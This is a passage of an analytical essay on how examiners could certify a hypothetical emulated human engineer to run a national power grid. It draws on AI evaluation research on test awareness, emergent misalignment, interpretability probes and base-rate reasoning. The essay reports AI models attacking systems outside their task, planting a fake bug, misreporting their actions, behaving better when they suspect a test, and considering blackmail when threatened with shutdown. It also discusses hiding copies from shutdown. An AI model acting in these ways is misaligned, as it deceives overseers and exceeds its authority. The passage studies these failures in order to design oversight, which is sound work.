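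Examiners could do something similar with the engineer by replaying the previous controller's shifts from the records. That would be a good test of how she handles storms and faults, but the records probably contain no occasion when the controller could have taken over the country. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable for this reason. Many of the risks that worry examiners arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such a task can reasonably suspect a test.

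*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a copy of the tested model to criticise each step of a scenario and choose the more realistic of two versions. Examiners could easily do the same with an emulation. They could tell one copy of the engineer about the test, ask her which details looked fake, and correct them before testing the others. But this works only if that copy wants the tests to succeed, because a dishonest copy could keep quiet about a mistake she expected the others to notice.

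### Edits that spread

The engineer's editors want to change only her honesty and vindictiveness. Experiments on language models give them reason to worry that other traits may change too. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. The method that improved honesty most raised the score to 79.4%, far above the original,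 but 24.2% of the model's other answers were still misaligned. Editors who tested only for honesty would have thought the repair had worked.

It isn't yet clear why the effects of narrow training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the training activates something like a bad character that the model already contained. When the researchers blocked a particular pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the same pattern to an untouched model, it misbehaved broadly. This is strong evidence about the models they used, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the general explanation as contested. It also cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

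Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. If the same were possible with emulations, examiners could decide where to look for damage before the edit was made. Without such predictions, they should test conduct that the edit was never meant to affect, such as how the engineer treats her children or plays cards.

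Good behaviour that the editors train into the engineer may spread, as bad behaviour did in these experiments. OpenAI tested Astra on hacking problems that were nearly impossible to solve honestly, with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not built training exercises with planted targets for this purpose, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If those penalties fully explain Astra's restraint, it carried over to a kind of temptation that was new to the model.

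### Knowing and doing

Human scores on tests of moral judgment correlate weakly with conduct, and models show a similar gap between stated values and behavior. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave humans and models a 40-item questionnaire about their values, then asked what they would do in specific scenarios. The answers matched only modestly in both groups. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found consistent mismatches even when the models had first reasoned explicitly about their values.

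The "actions" in both studies are only words, so the gap between what a model says and what it does with real tools could be larger or smaller than they suggest. Anthropic has more direct evidence from Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. An inspection of its internal state suggested it was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. An edit that only taught the engineer to recognise misconduct would not have prevented behaviour like this.

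The dialogue study also tested ways to close the gap, and checking and rewriting the final dialogue worked more reliably than intervening in the reasoning that led to it. This is a reason to have someone review the grid engineer's orders before they take effect, however well she reasons about them.

### Good results that did not carry over

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 to describe the model's alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". In July, the model was involved in a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. A certifier who had relied on the card would want to know what the tests had missed, although a single incident doesn't prove that the risk was higher than very low.

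*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) tested models in simulated versions of such situations. For most of the models, a majority of runs included speculation about whether the internet services in use were simulated. According to the investigation, this could bias the results in either direction.

Astra's perfect record with the planted target did not carry over to another test either. OpenAI had designed the planted-target test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In a different test by UK AISI, Astra faced a hard cybersecurity problem, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The OpenAI card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Examiners who design a test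 around a past failure may certify a mind that would still fail in a slightly different situation.

UK AISI accepts that its results would be much weaker evidence about real conduct if Astra attacked only because it had noticed that the targets were fake. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their instructions. After hundreds of convincing drills, the engineer might likewise black out a real city because she believed it was another drill.

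The drop from 60 attacks to 2 also fits what situationists would expect, since a few words in the instructions greatly changed the model's conduct. This is another reason to give the engineer published rules that specify exactly what she may not do.

### A test that stopped a release

Later in September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Test results can therefore lead a company to hold back a product it badly wants to sell, at least when the failures are plain enough.

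Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but worse at staying within its authority. The two changes may well be connected, because a model that never gives up will sometimes keep going when it should stop and ask. An edit to make the engineer more determined in a storm could go wrong in the same way.

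According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the behaviour and then reward future models for correct behaviour during training. This is reasonable, but if the rewards come from tests like those GPT-6.1 failed, those tests will be weaker evidence about its successors.

### How far this applies to an emulation

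Unlike these models, an unedited emulation would start with human motives that nobody had formed by grading its answers. Models learn from human writing, but a habit of looking for the grader may come partly from training on very large numbers of graded tasks, and the engineer never had that training.

An intelligent adult who knows that a certification programme exists would be hard to fool with a disguised test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. Models have improved since, but such an adult would probably start with an advantage over the ones in that study.

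Searching for a good edit makes the engineer's case more like that of an AI system. Editors who keep whichever version scores highest are selecting for good test results, as developers do in training, though far less efficiently. Choosing one edit from 10,000 provides about as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers (2¹³ is 8,192). That is far too little to create an elaborate strategy for deceiving examiners, but it may be enough to strengthen an existing one, since nearly all adults have behaved better for an inspector. Editors who ran hundreds of rounds, or who let a program adjust the emulation after every test, would come much closer to what AI companies do.

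It is harder to guess whether the effects of an edit would spread as widely in a brain as those of fine-tuning can in a model. The weak correlations between different kinds of honesty in Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren suggest that human character is not organised around a single good or bad persona. If so, an edit, whether good or bad, might have a less general effect on the engineer than on Llama.

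Examiners could borrow peralice's method. They would tell some copies of both the edited and the unedited engineer that they were in a test, and say nothing to the others. Suppose the unedited version commits a breach in 4% of situations when told and 6% when not, and the edited version in 0.1% and 3%. The edit has then halved her breaches when nobody mentions a test, but it has also made her behavior depend much more on whether she is told about one. If the told and untold copies behaved the same, the examiners would still have to find out whether she behaves the same way in and out of tests or whether the untold copies had assumed they were in one.

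## Inspecting the mind's internal state

Examiners can't just ask the untold copies what they believed, since a copy who wanted to pass could say she had suspected nothing. Shulman proposed observing the software as well as the conduct. An emulation's operators can pause her at any moment and read every variable in the model, which nobody can do with a living brain.

But operators can read a variable without knowing what it means. Suppose the engineer takes four seconds to refuse a bribe. A recording of that time contains the state of every simulated neuron. To decode a thought, the operators would have to work out from the recording that she was thinking about, for example, her daughter's school fees. Identifying a standing disposition means working out what she would have done if the offer had been ten times larger and she had been sure of secrecy. The operators can make the recording with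 little extra effort, but the certificate depends on the disposition, which may have left no obvious trace in it.

### What brain scans can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers typically give people a task and see which regions become more active. Reverse inference, which argues from an active region to what the person must have been thinking, is riskier. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised it in 2006. It is weak whenever a region is active in many kinds of thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active during 80% of the engineer's lies and 40% of her truthful answers. If she lies half the time, seeing the region active raises the chance that she is lying from 50% to only 67%.

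Lie detection by fMRI relies on reverse inference. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024), researchers usually assume that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to suppress it, so they look for signs of conflict. But an honest engineer may feel conflict when she admits an embarrassing mistake, and a practised liar may feel very little. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) reports that most studies found more activity in the prefrontal cortex during deception, but that even studies with similar procedures failed to fully replicate one another.

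Published accuracy rates for brain-based lie detection are often 90% or more. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* (2017) points out that these rates come from controlled conditions with willing and fairly relaxed subjects, so they don't show how well the method would work on a frightened suspect. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) explains that researchers can't easily find out from real cases either, because they would need to know who had lied, and a court's verdict is not a reliable guide. It adds that there is no generally accepted model of the mental processes involved in lying. Someone can even deceive by telling the truth in a sarcastic voice.

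Research on lasting traits mostly compares people with one another. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used scans of about 50,000 people to test how strongly brain measures correlate with cognitive ability and mental health. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16. A typical study has about 25 participants, few enough that chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.4. Chance therefore probably exaggerated many of the stronger correlations in earlier, smaller studies.

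Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, reply that methods which combine signals from many brain regions can work with fewer people. That may help with cognitive ability, where the links are strongest, but links to personality still have a poor record of replication. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) re-examines an earlier study and urges caution about such links, but does not conclude that none exist.

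### Predicting who will be arrested again

A study of prisoners in New Mexico is the closest brain imaging has come to a test of future conduct. Each man pressed a button whenever he saw an X and tried not to press it when he saw a K. Because 84% of the letters were X's, the men got into the habit of pressing and sometimes pressed for a K. Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, measured how strongly the anterior cingulate, a region involved in noticing errors and controlling impulses, responded to these mistakes. They then followed 96 offenders for up to four years after release. Those with a weak response had about twice the odds of rearrest, after adjusting for other risk factors.

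The brain measure improves predictions of rearrest only slightly. In the half of the group with the stronger response, 46% were arrested again, compared with 60% in the other half, a difference of about seven people. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, Poldrack (2013) tested how well the measure predicted rearrest for men whose data were not used to fit the model. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Adding the brain measure lowered the score from 0.214 to 0.207, an improvement Poldrack calls "exceedingly small".

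Later results are mixed. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added electrical recordings from the scalp and reported 83% accuracy. But the sample was only 45 men, all from the original study, and 83% was the best result from several models. *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (Allen, 2021) tested the original measure on 290 new men and 248 women and found "modest support" for using it to predict violent felonies in men and felonies in women. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) puts the accuracy of ordinary risk assessments at 65 to 75%, and cites studies that reached up to 82% with biological measures. Brain activity probably does contain some information about reoffending, but these studies don't justify much confidence in a prediction about any one person.

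Rearrest is also a poor proxy for the conduct that the engineer's certificate covers. Police probably catch impulsive offenders more often than careful ones, and someone who spent a year planning to take over a country's grid might have excellent impulse control.

### What an emulation would fix

Some of these problems come from the scanner. Steele and colleagues' equipment recorded the brain once every two seconds in blocks of about 58 cubic millimetres. If neurons were as dense there as in the cortex sample that researchers have mapped, each block would hold nearly a million of them. An emulation's operators could follow each neuron separately, thousands of times a second, and repeat the measurement from the same saved state. They could also tell whether she had lied in a staged situation by comparing her report with the simulation's record of which lines she cut.

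Better measurement would not be enough. Scanners already measure the thickness of the cortex with a reliability above 0.96, yet thickness is only weakly related to psychological traits. Measures of how activity in different regions rises and falls together are less reliable, at 0.48 in the children's data. If the correlation of 0.16 came from such a measure and a psychological test with a reliability of 0.90, removing all the measurement error would raise it only to 0.16 / √(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.24. More detailed recordings might show a stronger correlation, since honesty may depend on connections that a scanner blurs together. But nobody yet knows which connections those would be, and examiners would need to know that even if they had a complete recording.

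Copies don't solve the shortage of people either. To learn how the brains of honest and dishonest people differ, examiners would need emulations of thousands of different people. But Marek and colleagues note that effects are larger when researchers study brain injuries, interventions, or changes within one person. Emulations are well suited to such studies.

### What researchers can read in AI models

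Researchers with full access to an AI model can already record and change every variable in it. Their field, interpretability, therefore gives some idea of how much an examiner can learn from complete access without a complete theory.

Developers can look for character traits directly in a model's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one way to do this, the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues. Starting from a plain-language description of a trait, developers record the model's internal activity with and without the trait, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Developers can monitor how far the model moves in that direction, or push it the other way to suppress the trait.

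Examiners could try the same thing with copies of the engineer, some lying and some telling the truth. But if the lying copies were also more nervous, the direction would partly measure nerves, and a calm liar might look honest. The examiners would have to include nervous truth-tellers and calm liars in the comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read what a model is disposed to talk about, even if it never does. They calculated how a tiny change in the model's internal state at one stage of processing would alter its final state, from which it produces words, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

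J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the state at that stage, h_final is the final state at the same or a later point in the text, and E is the average. Multiplying a state by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was acting as a company's assistant when it read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list included "leverage", "survival", "threatening" and "murder". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so although the lens had apparently detected a thought, treating that thought as an intention would have been wrong every time. An honest engineer who is offered a bribe will also think about the money, if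 only long enough to understand the offer.

Sometimes the words did match the conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some software, failed, and decided to plant a fake one. "Panic" appeared on the list as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. A reading like this would help the engineer's examiners tell a deliberate breach from an honest mistake, which are counted separately for the certificate.

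### Looking for a hidden objective

It is harder to find a disposition that a mind is hiding. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that grade AI models' answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. They then tested whether teams of auditors, with or without access to the model's internals, could discover the objective. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to this model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the user asked for the product of 17 and 23, and never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

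This is encouraging, because an ordinary arithmetic question gave the model no opportunity to misbehave. But the researchers knew what the objective was and which words to count. The engineer's examiners would have to search without knowing the answer, and they might dismiss an odd word on a long list as noise. Gurnee and colleagues say that some of the lists make no sense to them at all.

A hidden disposition may also leave no sign outside the situations it concerns. The researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared on the list when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, but the lens showed no such signs on requests unrelated to programming. If the engineer would betray the public only for a president she admired, examiners might have to put that president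 in the scenario to see any sign of this disposition.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens can certify a model as safe. It detects only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words, so a list containing "minister", "threat" and "money" wouldn't show who was threatening whom. They also found that models can perform automatic, well-practised tasks without using the representations that the lens reads, so habitual lying might be harder to detect than a first lie.

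### Are language models easier to read than brains?

The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of emulations argues that we can see much more of what goes on inside language models than inside people. It adds that the effects of enhancing an emulated person would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing a system whose makers control its design.

The Jacobian lens illustrates the memo's point. A language model acts by producing words, so its internal states translate naturally into a vocabulary. The engineer also acts with her hands and face, and she may do much of her thinking in pictures or feelings she has no words for. Her brain rewires itself as she learns, so a method calibrated on her in January might be inaccurate by June, while a language model's connections normally stay fixed between rounds of training.

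An emulation, however, would be as open to recording and intervention as a language model is. People's brains also have a common layout, so a century of research on brain injuries and drugs would apply to the engineer, at least before the edit. Neuroscience also provides some theory. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, much of the work on the lens was inspired by a model of conscious thought that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed for the brain. And examiners know from their own lives what resentment and fear of humiliation are like, so they can guess better what to look for in a person than in a machine.

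The memo is probably right about the first emulations, since nobody will have practiced reading one. The advantage could shrink quickly once researchers have emulations to experiment on.

### When editors choose edits by what is inside

An internal measure seems harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it is still a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies if editors use it to select edits. Suppose examiners find a pattern of activity that appears in 90% of the engineer's lies. The editors try 10,000 edits and keep the one that produces the pattern least often. That edit may have made her honest, or it may have made her lie without the pattern, perhaps because lying has become so easy that she no longer has to think about it.

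An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how easily training can change the lens's word lists. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared more often on the lists, even when nobody interrupted the model. Its conduct also improved, so in this case the words were a good sign. But an editor paid by the number of ethical words on the list could look for changes that added the words without improving conduct.

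The best protection is to withhold the internal measure from the editors, as with any held-out test. In the model that cheated on programming tasks, later safety training weakened the signs of deception and reduced the misconduct, but eliminated neither. The training did not target the lens's readings, which may be why the lens remained informative.

### Changing the mechanism and predicting the conduct

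Examiners can get much stronger evidence by intervening. If they think a pattern of activity causes the engineer to behave well, they can suppress it in one copy, leave it intact in another, and see whether the two behave differently. Suppressing a pattern that merely accompanies good conduct should make no difference.

Gurnee and colleagues did this with the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared on the lists, which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with these words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognising the test had accounted for part of its good behaviour but not most of it. The same experiment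 would help with copies of the engineer who might have guessed they were in a test, since examiners could weaken that suspicion and watch what they did.

They also suppressed the ethical words in Haiku to see whether those words explained its improvement. The scores below measure dishonesty on two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, the model had to report on work that included a fabricated bug. In the other, it had instructions to mislead a user.

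| | Fabricated bug | Misleading instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words suppressed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words suppressed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, suppressing the words removed most of the trained model's improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, which is good evidence that the words caused the improvement. The second result is weaker evidence than the trained model's 0.18 rise suggests, because the original model's score rose too, by 0.10, so only 0.08 of the rise was specific to the training.

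The engineer's examiners should write down their predictions before they intervene. In the earlier example, the unedited version committed a breach in 40 of 1,000 situations and the edited version in 20. Suppose the editors say the edit works by strengthening her concern for the people affected. Suppressing that concern in the edited version should then bring her breaches back to about 40, while suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same size should leave them near 20. Strengthening the concern in the unedited version should also reduce her breaches. If suppressing the concern raises the count only to 25, most of the improvement has some other cause, and the editors have misunderstood how their edit works.

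Examiners who knew the cause could also predict where the edit might fail. If she behaves well because she pictures the people a blackout would hurt, she may behave worse when she sees them only as a number on a screen. Examiners could test that prediction with situations in which the victims are far away and nobody describes them. A national grid controller would face many such situations, and the designers of the original tests might have thought of very few.

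Interventions can mislead as well. Suppressing activity may damage something else, and a copy too confused to plan a fraud will look honest. Brains may also have several mechanisms for producing the same behaviour. If one takes over when another is suppressed, examiners could wrongly conclude that the suppressed one had never mattered.

A successful series of causal tests could justify more confidence before the behavioural trials begin, and Littlewood and Strigini showed how much depends on that initial confidence. But the tests wouldn't establish a breach rate of one in 100,000, and the mechanism would have to keep working once she held real power, which is the hardest situation to stage.

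## Deciding on the evidence, and when to decide again

Once the examiners have finished their trials and interventions, somebody has to decide whether to give the engineer control of the grid. Employers, bar examiners and security agencies already make similar decisions about ordinary people, and researchers have compared some of those decisions with how the people later behaved.

### Institutions that already certify character

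Many employers give job applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict theft and other misconduct at work. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), combined 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. It estimated that scores correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance and found that they also predict misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), reported less encouraging results. Scores correlated at 0.42 with misconduct that people reported themselves, but at only 0.11 with misconduct reported by others and 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records.

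The two teams disagreed about which studies to count. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that their critics had used only part of the data and included scales that are not integrity tests. The critics replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria.

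Employers' records probably make the tests look worse than they are, since they include only the thefts that somebody noticed. But a certifier should start from the lower figures, because self-reports can inflate the correlation here as they can for moral identity scales. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.15 gives someone in the better half on the test about a 55% chance of being in the better half for conduct. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, an earlier technical report, also found that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone, which makes them less useful to anyone worried about one particular betrayal.

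American lawyers have to satisfy a state's bar examiners that they have good moral character. The examiners look at applicants' criminal, financial and academic records, and often their mental health. They refuse very few people. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) gives an estimate of 0.14% a year for Connecticut and figures of 0.18 to 1% for some other states.

*The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), by Levin and two colleagues, compared the applications of 1,343 Connecticut lawyers with their later disciplinary records. About 2.4% of all the lawyers who joined the state's bar in the years studied had been disciplined by 2009. The researchers put all the information from the applications into a statistical model and counted it as predicting discipline when it estimated the chance at above 50%. The model correctly identified two of the 145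 disciplined lawyers and wrongly flagged none of the other 1,198.

A threshold of 50% is very high for such a rare event. Bar examiners could choose a lower one, but they would then turn away many good lawyers. For example, 23.8% of the disciplined lawyers had reported delinquent credit accounts when they applied, compared with 7.2% of the others. At those rates, if Connecticut had rejected everyone with such accounts, it would have excluded about 34 applicants who were later disciplined and about 420 who were not, out of 6,000.

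Bad debts may not even be good evidence of character. Levin suggests that applicants with debts may come from poorer families, attend lower-ranked law schools and end up in small firms, where lawyers are more likely to face discipline for things like unreturned phone calls. Several items on the application were also more closely linked to minor than to severe discipline. The engineer's certifier should likewise check whether a test that predicts late paperwork also predicts corruption.

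It is also hard to learn from rejections. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale to the bar. He was a white supremacist who later received a 40-year prison sentence for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. Nobody knows what he would have done as a lawyer, even though the refusal looks like a success. Examiners could at least run a rejected version of the engineer through further trials, though without giving her control of the real grid.

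### When wrongdoers are rare

What a test result means depends largely on the base rate, the share of people who have the property being tested for. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 imaginary government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph more accurate than the research supports and considers two settings, a sensitive one that catches most of the spies and a strict one that avoids accusing loyal people. The last two rows below are calculated from the council's figures.

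| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The strict setting classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

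The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter spies or prompt confessions, largely because people believe in it. That belief can also make an agency careless about its other precautions. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the findings, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to ending it.

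The table is less discouraging for someone filling only one post. An employer can't dismiss 1,598 loyal people to catch eight spies, but a government choosing one controller could reject a sixth of the loyal candidates and still have thousands left. Under the sensitive setting, its risk of appointing a spy would fall from 0.1% to about 0.02%. But the spies who pass may be the cleverest ones, and the council warned that people with the strongest reasons to beat the polygraph may also have the means.

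Assessments of whether offenders will be violent again have the same problem. Suppose an assessment correctly labels 70% of those who will be violent again as dangerous and 70% of the others as safe, roughly the accuracy researchers report for ordinary risk assessments in forensic mental healthcare. If half of a group would be violent again, the label "dangerous" is right 70% of the time. If only one in twenty would, it is right 11% of the time. The label "safe" is then right 98% of the time, but a parole board that released everybody would be right 95% of the time.

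Nobody knows the base rate of misconduct among edited emulations. The share of bank clerks who steal doesn't help much in estimating it, because clerks never have the chance to take over a country.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a certifier's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of trustworthy minds that pass ÷ share of untrustworthy minds that pass)

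Suppose the certifier starts 90% sure that the engineer is trustworthy, which is odds of 9 to 1. She passes a test that 99% of trustworthy minds and 60% of untrustworthy minds pass. The odds become 9 × 0.99/0.60, or about 15 to 1, so the certifier should be about 94% sure. If 99% of untrustworthy minds would pass too, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the certifier should still be 90% sure, however long and expensive the test was.

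Each further pass multiplies the odds again if the tests are independent, meaning that an untrustworthy mind that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. After ten such tests the odds would be about 1,350 to 1. But suppose a fifth of untrustworthy minds can recognise every test and always pass, while the rest pass each test half the time. The share that passes any single test is still 60%, but ten passes are now much weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

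| Tests passed | Chance she is untrustworthy, if tests are independent | Chance she is untrustworthy, if a fifth of bad minds recognise them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.0005% | 2.6% |

A certifier who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk after ten tests by a factor of about 32. The risk starts to rise in the last row. A trustworthy mind fails one test in a hundred by chance, but a mind that recognises tests never fails, so a very long perfect record becomes slight evidence against the candidate.

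A test with a different weakness would help more. Nearly all the untrustworthy minds that pass ten tests can recognise tests. If an inspection of their internal activity caught 70% of those minds and still passed 99% of trustworthy ones, one clean inspection would cut the remaining risk from 2.4% to about 0.7%. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different screening methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

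The hardest number to find for this calculation is the share of untrustworthy minds that pass, because measuring it requires minds that examiners already know to be untrustworthy. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 90%. A sceptic who began at 50% would be only 62% sure after the first test. A certifier should therefore publish the starting figure and the reasons for it, so that readers can redo the calculation with their own.

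### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that by trusting the engineer, the public gains one unit if she is trustworthy and loses 1,000 units if she isn't. If q is the chance that she is untrustworthy, appointing her is worthwhile only when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 1,000. So q must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

After one test, the certifier put q at 6.3%, which is 63 times the limit for the grid. The same evidence would be enough for a post where misplaced trust did only ten times as much harm as well-placed trust did good, because the limit there is about 9%. So evidence that would qualify her to manage an office might be far from enough for the grid.

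This calculation compares appointing her with leaving the post empty, but somebody has to run the grid. If the human who would otherwise run it has a 2% chance of being untrustworthy and could do as much damage, the engineer is the better choice whenever her chance is below 2%. Refusing her a certificate because she misses the 0.1% standard would then make the public less safe. This seems to me the best objection to very strict certification, since the human controller hasn't been through two million trials either.

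However, the human may be able to do less damage. If the engineer's speed and copies let her do ten times as much damage, she is the better choice only if her chance is below about 0.2%. Officials also know far more about how human controllers go wrong, and have had decades to build safeguards.

Shulman expected that one country's success with emulations could push others to abandon their restrictions, for fear of falling behind economically or militarily. If a hostile neighbour is about to put an uncertified mind in charge of its army, waiting another five years for evidence is also risky. But every company that wants its product approved can make this argument, which is hard to check. The certifier should report the estimated risk without adjusting it for the neighbour, and let the government decide whether the neighbour justifies taking that risk. If the certifier quietly lowers the standard,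 the public will think the engineer is safer than the evidence shows.

### Powers that somebody can take back

A government that isn't sure enough of the engineer to give her the whole grid could give her less authority. This lowers the confidence required only if it reduces the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. If she runs only one small town's grid, both may fall to a hundredth of what they were, and the required confidence would stay the same.

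It would be better to withhold the powers that matter most in a catastrophe. Suppose a human has to approve any blackout that affects more than 50,000 people, but the engineer does everything else. The public might keep 90% of the benefit while the worst harm falls by 99%, from 1,000 units to ten. The engineer would then need only about a 92% chance of being trustworthy, which she reached after one test. This safeguard requires a human who can actually refuse. If requests arrive every ten minutes during a storm and the engineer is always right, the human will soon approve them without reading them.

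Some states admit lawyers on conditions, which may include drug tests or monitoring. Of 44 lawyers whom Florida admitted conditionally in 1998 and 1999, ten (23%) later faced discipline, compared with 2.4% in Connecticut. Such results can be hard to interpret because, as Levin notes, monitors may have caught more of the Florida lawyers' misconduct, and some were in trouble only for breaking the conditions, for example by missing a drug test. A closely watched engineer might also have a worse record than an unwatched one who behaved just as well.

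A revocable grant is useful only if somebody notices the misconduct in time and can still remove the person who holds it. In Connecticut, an average of 10.7 years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to discipline. That may be tolerable when the misconduct is careless paperwork, but a controller could seize the power grid in an afternoon, before anyone could hold a hearing. The people who can switch her off should therefore have a supply of electricity that she does not control.

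They would also have to be sure they had switched off every copy. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson imagines an emulation called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Regulations would make the workers cost $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson thinks stopping him might mean inspecting every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson was arguing about wages, but a controller who expected to lose her job would have at least as strong a reason to hide a copy.

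### Drift, retesting and resets

A certificate also becomes less reliable as the engineer changes. Suppose the tests leave a 0.05% chance that she is untrustworthy, half the limit of 0.1%, and each year of work adds a 1% chance that she becomes so. The total risk would exceed the limit after about 18 days. A one-year certificate makes sense only if the added yearly risk is below about 0.05%, and nobody knows what that risk would be.

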